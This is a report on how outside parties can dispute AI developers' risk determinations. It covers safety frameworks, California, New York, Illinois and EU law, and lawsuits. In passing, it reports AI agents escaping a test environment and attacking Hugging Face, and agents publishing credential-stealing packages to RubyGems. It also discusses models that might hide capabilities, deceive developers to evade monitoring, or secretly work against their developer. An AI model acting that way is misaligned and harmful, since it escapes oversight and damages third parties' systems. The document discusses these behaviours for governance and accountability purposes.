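# How outside parties can contest an AI developer's risk determinations

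## What is an AI developer's risk determination, and what would it mean to contest one?

A risk determination is an AI developer's stated conclusion about how dangerous a model is, for example that the model falls below a danger threshold, or that the company can release it safely with certain safeguards. Companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, publish these conclusions when they release a model or at regular intervals. The company runs most of the tests itself, sets the threshold, and decides how to act on the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent inspection of AI companies, observes that people outside the companies bear the risks of these systems but have little ability to scrutinise or contest them.

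Contesting a determination means taking a dispute over it to someone who can require an answer, a correction or a remedy. This differs from publishing a criticism, which the developer can ignore. In this report, outside parties are independent researchers, advocacy groups and affected members of the public, but not the developer, its regulator or an auditor it hired.

### How a developer reaches a determination

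A developer's risk determination starts from its safety framework, a published document that sets out which dangers the developer tests for, what thresholds it uses and what it will do when a model crosses one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies with such a document. In the ideal version that the paper describes, if a measure of risk reaches a set level, the safeguards must reach a matching level, and a developer that cannot get them there pauses.

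One current framework, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July and covers four dangers: models that help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, models that replace the rare expertise needed to invent new ones, models in high-stakes settings that have harmful goals of their own, and models that automate research and development.

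A threshold is the point at which a danger calls for stronger measures. Anthropic's threshold for automated research has two tests, and meeting either is enough. The first is met if the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is met if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier pace, and automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, progress is 3 × 3 = 9-fold, and two such years give 9 × 9 = 81-fold. A year's progress would therefore have to be 81-fold, not 18-fold, to count as double the pace.

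The developer then tests the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the company's November release, has separate sets of tests for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, followed by sections on threats and safeguards. OpenAI sorts the results into levels, and the top two are High and Critical. It rated the larger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, Critical for cybersecurity and High in the other two categories, while the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol fell below High on self-improvement, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) announced that an earlier Astra model was the company's first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, that model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected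 systems without a person guiding each step. This finding obliged OpenAI to add stronger safeguards.

At Anthropic, staff experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months and collect internal criticism of it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission. Anthropic needs approval from both only when its case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks. Anthropic publishes the report with redactions.

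The reasoning in such a report often takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes this kind of argument about the danger that its models might secretly work against the company. Its eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims, include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment (goals at odds with the developer's) is very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably catch much of what remained. The claims lead to an overall rating. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, gives that rating as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report. This layout makes it easier for a challenger to dispute one claim and ask whether the rating still holds without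 it.

Reaching the conclusion still takes judgment. When Anthropic decided in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, it conceded that ruling the threshold out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The difficulty has since grown. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet its current research threshold. The next day it stated in a share prospectus that the company had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, pointed out that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's rate of progress. Zinner also noted that the public does not have enough of the forecasts to check the prospectus statement.

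### Four things an outsider may dispute

A hypothetical case helps to distinguish the possible complaints. Suppose a company called Larkfield announces that its new model falls below its threshold for biological weapons. Under Larkfield's framework, a model reaches the threshold if it doubles novices' success rate on a harmless laboratory task that stands in for the dangerous one. The framework also commits the company to testing the final version of the model. In the trial, 3 of 12 novices succeed with the model's help and 2 of 12 without it, a 50% increase. Larkfield adds in its press release that independent experts confirmed the finding.

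| The complaint | Evidence that would prove it | Who could decide |
|---|---|---|
| The tests do not support the conclusion: with 12 people in each group, the true effect could easily be more than a doubling. | The trial data and a statistical analysis | A technical panel with access to the data |
| Larkfield did not follow its own framework: it tested an earlier version of the model. | Dated test logs and version records | A regulator or court able to compare the company's conduct with its document |
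| The framework's standard is inadequate: an increase of half is already too dangerous. | Estimates of the harm that would follow, and the limits that other industries accept | A legislature, or a regulator with power to set limits |
| The public statement is false: the experts saw only the test plan. | The experts' contract and correspondence | A consumer-protection or securities authority, or a court |

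Larkfield could lose on any one of these and win on the other three. The same is true of real determinations, and the published reviews of Anthropic's reports contain examples.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined whether the evidence supported the conclusion in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) found that a staff survey central to the argument offered little evidence either way, partly because of its small sample and its framing, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A challenger can therefore be right that a developer's reasoning fails even when its determination is still justified. In that case, the appropriate remedy is a better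 argument, not the model's withdrawal.

It can be easy to tell whether a developer followed its framework when the commitment is a date or a number. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Looser wording is harder to enforce. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including a pause in development, so an outsider cannot tell whether the company kept its word.

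The November prospectus raises such a problem. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. The wording is unclear about whether this duty applies to the next report if the company has met the threshold through its expected rate of progress but no released model has crossed it. The policy leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic may commission a review anyway, as it has before, but an outsider who reads the duty differently has no one to appeal to under the policy.

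Critics can dispute whether a developer's standard is adequate even when the developer keeps every promise. GovAI, a research institute, recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. Version 3.0, of February 2026, separated the company's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful set the pace. Someone might accept that Anthropic follows the new version and still think the standard too low. Stelling and colleagues provide some support for that view. They scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power,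 and the median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, on a version that predates the 2026 rewrite. Every company scored under 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. But the scores measure what companies have written down, not what they do, and they can't be used to settle how much risk the public should accept.

Whether public statements are true is a separate question, and an accurate statement can still leave the wrong impression. In its August report, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators put the acceleration of its progress at "less than a factor of 2". METR had seen the unredacted version. According to Zinner, it calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures and thought the public text understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but considered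 it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Statements can also be wrong by honest mistake. The August report disclosed that Anthropic had previously failed to notice an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous requests. Whether such an error gives anyone a claim depends on the law the challenger invokes.

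### How contesting differs from auditing, whistleblowing and suing for damages

An auditor sees much more than an outsider but usually needs the developer's invitation. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous verification of developers' safety claims by third parties with deep, secure access to non-public information. METR's reviews come close to this, but their access came with conditions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. In November, Anthropic redacted from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence that the reviewers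 had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but it could not order Anthropic to change the report. A challenger needs no invitation and can turn to a decision-maker with the power to compel a response, but often has far less evidence.

Whistleblowers work inside the company or used to. Anthropic's policy gives staff a channel for reporting suspected breaches, anonymously if they wish, and commits the company to investigating promptly. The public cannot use that channel, but an employee may disclose a document that an outside challenger needs as evidence.

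Contesting a risk determination is a way to act before harm occurs, whereas a suit for damages begins after someone has been harmed. Such a suit can reach conduct that no AI statute covers, because American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable and not merely by what was customary, as *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) explains. The paper cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat owner breached the duty of care by failing to carry a working radio receiver, even though most tugs had none. By the same logic, an AI company could not defend a weak safety practice simply by showing that its competitors did the same. But compensation has limits when the feared harm is a catastrophe. The paper notes that American law caps the liability of nuclear operators, and that the cap does not limit the damage an accident could do.

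A challenger who goes to court must show standing, a sufficient stake in the dispute, which usually means a concrete injury. That is hard to show when the complaint is that a model slightly raises the risk to everybody. The burden of proof determines which side must convince the decision-maker. If the outsider bears it but the developer holds the data, gaps in the evidence favour the developer. The remedy is what the decision-maker can order, such as a corrected report, new tests, a penalty or a halt to the model's use.

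### Why environmental law is the comparison

Writers on AI risk, including Kierans et al. and Stelling et al., often look to nuclear power and aviation. Those industries offer many lessons on how a company should manage danger and how inspectors should check its work, but environmental law has a longer record of challenges by people who are neither the company nor the inspector. For about half a century, US statutes have allowed citizen suits, in which private persons sue violators of pollution law or agencies that failed in a duty. In Europe, the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on environmental information, public participation and access to justice, has an independent Compliance Committee that examines complaints from members of the public.

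Water pollution raises similar problems. An American factory with a permit to discharge wastewater measures its own discharge and reports the results to the authorities, much as an AI developer tests its own model. Pollution may harm thousands of people a little, so that no single victim has enough at stake to pay for a lawsuit. The responsible agency may also fail to act because it is short of staff, has other priorities or does not want to fight a large employer, and citizen suits exist largely for such cases.

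The comparison has serious limits. A discharge permit typically contains numbers set by a public authority, and a factory's own report of a higher number is strong evidence of a violation. An AI developer writes its own thresholds, often in words that call for judgement, and can rewrite them. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, some with only minor changes. Discharge reports are also generally public, whereas much of the evidence on AI risk is confidential, and some of it would be dangerous to publish.

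A dispute about an AI model may depend on a forecast of harm that has never occurred, whereas many pollution cases concern a discharge that has already happened. Stelling and colleagues warn that some of the possible harms from AI would be irreversible, which rules out learning from accidents as older industries did. They also raise the possibility that a model could hide dangerous capabilities during testing, a problem that does not arise when sampling wastewater.

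Another difficulty is that lawsuits commonly take years, while only eleven weeks separated OpenAI's September announcement about Astra from its release of GPT-6.2. A court could easily end up ruling on a model that its developer had already replaced. The Aarhus procedure also differs in that its complaints concern governments that have failed to honour the treaty, not companies. Its history is therefore more useful for judging how a review body handles complaints from the public than for learning how to hold a firm to its own safety claims.

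## What can outsiders do under today's AI laws?

Under the laws that govern the most capable AI models, outsiders can alert an authority to a suspected breach, but the authority seldom has to answer them. Only the EU's AI Act gives any outside group a plausible way to sue over a breach. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that follow a common pattern. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's approach, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims. The public can read what the companies disclose but has no formal part in the checking.

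| Law | What an outsider can file | Must anyone answer? | Who can sue over a breach of the safety duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A report of a serious safety incident | No; the state "may" review it | The attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | An informal tip | No | The attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
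| Illinois SB 315, main duties from January 2028 | An informal tip | No | The attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, model rules enforceable since August 2026 | A formal complaint, mainly for companies that build on the model | No fixed duty to decide | The European Commission imposes fines itself; consumer bodies may be able to sue | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

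### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, summaries of their risk assessments. They still choose what to commit to in the framework, but they are now legally required to follow it.

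California's SB 53 lets anyone report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The report must give the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies. The office must review reports from developers, but it "may" review those from the public, and it has no duty to reply. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting in 2027, the office will produce a yearly summary that combines and anonymises the incidents it has reviewed.

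This reporting channel is poorly suited to disputing a risk determination. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Someone who thinks a company has misread its test results has no incident to report. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Even that attack fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

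The act also requires developers to give people a way to contact them, but does not require a response. An outsider who wants the law enforced must persuade the attorney general. The state can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The penalty depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the penalties cover.

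The statute provides that the penalty "shall be recovered in a civil action brought only by the Attorney General". Read strictly, this sentence limits who may collect penalties and does not bar others from enforcing the underlying duties. But another part of the act allows safety employees to sue if their company retaliates against them for reporting a danger. The legislature evidently knew how to write a private right of action and wrote one only for employees, so it is hard to argue that members of the public can sue under the act too. In an employee's suit, once the employee shows that reporting contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. If the employee wins, the court can order the company to pay the employee's legal fees.

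Outsiders may still be able to cite a breach of SB 53 in a case under another law. The act preserves existing rights and remedies, and it does not forbid courts from treating a developer's failure to follow its framework as evidence.

Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have given outsiders more information. *SB 53* (2025), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a version that required developers to state how far outside bodies could reproduce their assessments and, if releasing a model would pose a catastrophic risk, to explain why they were going ahead. The committee also proposed annual independent audits from 2030. The final text includes none of these provisions. A later analysis by the same committee lists other late changes, including a reduction of the maximum penalty from $10 million and an exemption for false statements that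 a company made reasonably and in good faith.

An outsider may not be able to tell whether the act applies. LawAI, a legal research institute, writes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that public data do not show whether the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack had crossed the 10²⁶ threshold. LawAI also warns that more efficient algorithms will produce very capable models below that threshold. A challenger with good evidence of danger could therefore lose because the developer used too little computing power for the act to apply.

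California has since added rules for auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). One sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and the other creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029. Neither bill addresses who may complain.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the act taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity under the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. This meant OpenAI considered the model capable enough to help cause significant harm through hacking.

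*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the complaint by The Midas Project, a watchdog group. The group argued that, under OpenAI's framework, a "high" cybersecurity rating also required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for instance by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. It said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards. If so, OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore the law.

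OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only when a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report that accompanied the model. It also argued that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy. OpenAI had no definitive test for this, so it relied on the judgement of internal experts and on proxy tests, which measure something related.

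The critics rejected both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, wrote that the framework did not seem ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so OpenAI could not be sure that the new one fell short. It added that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release.

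If the Midas Project reads the framework correctly, autonomy does not matter and the group can make most of its case from public documents, because OpenAI argued that the safeguards were unnecessary, not that it had applied them. If OpenAI's reading is correct, the dispute depends on whether the proxy tests were good enough, and the company holds most of the evidence on that.

SB 53 does not specify who resolves an ambiguity in a framework. A court might defer to the company that wrote it, which would reward vague drafting, or it might interpret the ambiguity against the company, as courts sometimes do with contracts. The act's good-faith exemption covers statements, so a reasonable misreading could excuse OpenAI for announcing that it had complied, but the act has no such exemption for failing to comply. The act also lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and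 a justification within 30 days, so OpenAI could have avoided the problem lawfully.

Nolan reported that penalties could run into millions of dollars, which would require several violations at $1 million each. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not comment on investigations, including whether one existed. No penalty, settlement or published finding appears to have followed by early December 2026. The attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, but the heading of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited unfair-competition and nuisance law, not SB 53.

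This silence could mean that the state accepted OpenAI's reading without ruling on it, decided that the case was too small to pursue, or is still investigating. The Midas Project has no right under SB 53 to find out which, and no way to appeal.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles SB 53 because of amendments she negotiated with the legislature. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act gives private persons no right to sue. An outsider can send evidence to the attorney general or the new office but cannot force either to use it.

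Illinois went further on verification. Its legislature passed SB 315 by 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. The law firm Akerman analysed the bill while it awaited Governor J.B. Pritzker's signature, but later accounts treat it as law. Ziosi counts Illinois among the states that have followed California, and Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* lists SB 315 beside the California and New York acts.

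According to Akerman, the Illinois bill's main duties start on 1 January 2028, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The penalties match New York's. Akerman considers it an open question whether private litigants could use a violation to support a claim under another statute, such as a general consumer-protection law.

The new element is an annual audit. Each large developer must hire an independent auditor in whom it has no financial interest, and give the auditor the unredacted versions of its published documents. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied and identifies any material deviations. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send copies to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

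In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor with access to the internal tests would have to judge whether the developer had followed its framework. The Midas Project could then have cited an independent finding instead of relying on its own reading of public documents. But an annual audit might come many months after a release, and the company chooses and pays the auditor.

It is also unclear whether there will be enough competent auditors. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objected that Illinois had no standards or qualified evaluators for the process it required. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that a robust set of auditors was developing and would include large international accounting firms. Akerman thought the concern was substantial and noted that there was no broadly recognised certification for such audits.

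### The European Union's AI Act

The EU AI Act provides more ways to complain than the state laws, but the one open to everybody is poorly suited to disputes about frontier models because the Act distinguishes between models and systems. LawAI explains that a model is essentially a set of trained numerical weights, while a system is a particular setup that people can use, such as a chatbot. National market surveillance authorities, which police product safety, oversee most systems. Only the European Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

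These rules require the providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale dangers to the public, and to report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order its provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

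Article 85 of the EU AI Act allows any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach of the act to complain to a market surveillance authority, even if they have not been harmed. The authority must take the complaint into account and handle it under its own procedures, but the article sets no deadline and does not require a decision. The larger problem for anyone disputing a risk determination is that these national authorities cannot enforce the act's rules on models. Article 75 partly addresses this by giving the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over a system when the same company makes both the system and its underlying model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. An outsider could therefore try complaining to the AI Office about ChatGPT, but it is unclear whether the complaint could also cover OpenAI's duties for the underlying model.

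Article 89 allows complaints about breaches of the model rules, but only from downstream providers, the companies that build a model into their own AI systems. The complaint must identify the provisions at issue, describe the facts and give reasons. A software firm that depends on a model could complain if it believed the developer had skipped a required risk assessment, although it might hesitate to accuse its own supplier. Advocacy groups and researchers do not normally qualify. One that offered the public a tool built on the model might, but the drafters evidently had businesses in mind.

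Article 90 of the EU AI Act comes closest to allowing a direct challenge to a developer's safety claim. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office, and it may send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. It does not have to show that the developer broke a rule. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but it is not obliged to act. An outside researcher with evidence that a developer had underrated a danger could send it to the panel's members, who are better able to judge technical evidence than most authorities. However, the researcher has no right to an alert.

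Consumer organisations may have a stronger option, because Article 110 lets them enforce the AI Act under the Representative Actions Directive of 2020. An organisation that an EU country has approved for this purpose can ask a national court to stop a breach that harms, or may harm, consumers' collective interests. To obtain such an order, it does not have to prove that any consumer lost money or that the company was negligent. This avoids the standing problem that a challenger would face in an American court.

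It is uncertain whether the option extends to risk determinations. A developer could argue that the Commission's exclusive power to enforce the model rules prevents a consumer body from bringing the same complaint before a national court. It could also argue that a risk of catastrophe threatens the public at large, not people as consumers. The consumer body could answer that the directive covers breaches that "may harm" consumers, and that people who use a model are among those it endangers. Until a court decides, an organisation that brings such a case would take a considerable financial risk.

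The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, so how it will treat outside complaints is also uncertain. The best-documented dealings between developers and the AI Office come from the developers' own reports. OpenAI told the office about the Hugging Face attack. According to LawAI, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

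The reason may be the act's definition of a serious incident, which includes death, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property. LawAI notes that "property" appears to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines extend the reporting duty to serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind companies or courts. An outsider who discovered an unreported incident could inform the AI Office, but the company might have had no clear duty to report it.

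The Commission has indicated that it will focus on whether companies keep to the Code of Practice, a voluntary document they can sign and follow to show compliance. OpenAI has signed it. The code gives outsiders a common standard for judging a company's conduct, which the American laws lack because each developer writes its own framework.

### The challenge to California's AB 2013

The Midas Project built its complaint by comparing OpenAI's framework with the safety report for a particular model. SB 53 now requires both kinds of document, but a pending lawsuit over another California law could make such requirements harder to defend. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data covering twelve topics, including where the data came from and whether they contain personal information. AB 2013 does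 not deal with safety testing, but like SB 53 it requires developers to publish information. The company argues that the law violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it.

The result may depend on which test the court applies. The most lenient test lets a state require a business to disclose factual, uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. Strict scrutiny, which SpaceXAI wants the court to apply, requires a compelling interest and a law tightly fitted to it, and few disclosure laws would probably meet that standard.

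Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes SpaceXAI's claim that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" for developing similar models. The company says even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect, and that forcing it to reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property without compensation. It also considers the law too vague and doubts that consumers would gain anything from the summaries.

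California replies that the summaries state ordinary facts about a product and help people compare AI systems and judge where their biases might come from. The law requires high-level descriptions, and the state says SpaceXAI has not identified a specific trade secret that the company would have to publish. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief in which the institute supported the law and argued that large technology companies control what the public can learn about their systems.

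In March 2026 District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He applied intermediate scrutiny and found that the company had not shown it was likely to win. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could make use of the information (quoted in Reason, 2026). SpaceXAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, which heard the case on 18 November. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that one judge asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. As of 28 November the court had not published a decision, and the law remained in effect.

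A ruling could affect SB 53 because that act also compels companies to publish information about their products. In its injunction motion, xAI made the First Amendment claim only "as applied to xAI", so the court could limit its ruling to that company. But if the judges explain which test governs disclosures by AI developers, lower courts in the region will have to follow their reasoning in any challenge to SB 53. Courts in New York and Illinois would not have to, though they might find it persuasive.

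The safety laws are in some ways easier to defend than AB 2013. The state's interest in preventing mass casualties is stronger than its interest in helping consumers compare products. Akerman also distinguishes the Illinois law from an earlier California statute, which the Ninth Circuit found problematic because it forced social media companies to reveal their opinions on contentious matters such as hate speech. A safety framework describes the procedures a company has adopted, which looks more like fact than opinion.

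In another respect, SB 53's disclosure rules are more exposed to a First Amendment challenge than the rules on training data. Concluding that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe takes more judgement than reporting the size of a dataset, and a developer could argue that the state is forcing it to take a position on a disputed question. California could therefore win the case over training data and still lose parts of SB 53. The ban on misleading statements would probably be the most secure part, since the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, but it would help outsiders less if companies could avoid making detailed statements.

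Supporters of the law think the worst outcome is unlikely. Transformer quoted Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, who thought SpaceXAI's chances "probably pretty low" but the possible damage very large. A lesser danger is that the Ninth Circuit upholds AB 2013 under intermediate scrutiny instead of the lenient test that California wants, which would give companies firmer grounds for challenging other disclosure laws. A judge who took such a challenge seriously could suspend a law while the case continued, and a developer might release several models before the public regained the right to see its assessments.

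## Can advocacy groups sue AI developers under general law?

Advocacy groups can sue AI developers under laws that apply to every business. In California they have a realistic chance of establishing standing, but a much smaller chance of winning a broad order. The leading test case is a lawsuit that four nonprofits filed in San Francisco Superior Court on 12 November 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. The nonprofits, which are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, want a judge to stop the companies from building more capable models.

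Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) found no ruling in the case and no formal response from any defendant as of 13 November. Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately reply, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. California normally gives a defendant 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so no answer was due before mid-December.

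### The claim and the order sought

The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Because the UCL covers "unlawful" practices, a court can treat a breach of almost any other law as unfair competition, even if that law gives private persons no right to sue. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the California Supreme Court allowed a UCL claim against shops accused of selling cigarettes to minors, although only public prosecutors could enforce the criminal law involved.

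According to Bot Mutiny, the groups call five practices unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves recursively; developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence; and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control. They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which in California means a substantial and unreasonable interference with something a community shares, such as public health. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reported that the groups accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems.

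A private person can normally sue over a public nuisance only if they have suffered a special injury that the rest of the public did not. Advocacy groups may avoid that rule by presenting the nuisance as an unlawful business practice under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). Developers can reply that the UCL should not be used to avoid the special injury requirement.

The claim about hacking is probably the strongest of the five, since breaking into computers is already illegal. But the companies can argue that computer-crime laws punish people who act knowingly, and that no one at the companies told the AI agents to attack. The claim about developing AGI is weaker because no California statute forbids that work. The groups would have to show that the work is itself a nuisance, or that it is "unfair", a word whose meaning California courts have never fully settled.

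The groups want a two-part injunction, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The first part would bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best one on the day of filing. The second would bar the companies from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable AI. A judge would decide the case without a jury, because the California Supreme Court held in 2020 that there is no right to a jury trial for UCL claims.

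### The companies' own warnings as evidence

Much of the groups' evidence consists of what AI companies and their leaders have said about the danger. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites a Google DeepMind paper that describes AGI by 2030 as plausible and warns of harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and Anthropic's amended share prospectus, which warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

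Courts usually exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof that what it says is true. But litigants can generally use their opponents' own statements against them. This exception fits some of the quotations better than others. OpenAI can object that Sam Altman was not speaking for the company when he said AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", because he said it in 2015, the year OpenAI was founded and before he became its chief executive. It would be harder for Anthropic to make that objection about its prospectus, because the company issued it under securities laws that penalise false statements. However, companies routinely list remote dangers in prospectuses to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits.

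These statements are better evidence of what the companies knew than of how likely a disaster is. Amodei's 25% covers the whole future of AI, including what other companies and governments do, so a judge cannot use it to calculate how much danger the next Anthropic model would add. The companies can also cite their formal risk determinations. In August, for instance, Anthropic rated the risk of its models secretly working against it as "low". If Anthropic relied on that rating in court, the groups could demand the underlying evidence and call experts to dispute the rating. The judge might then have to decide whether the rating was justified, a decision that no outsider can require under the AI laws.

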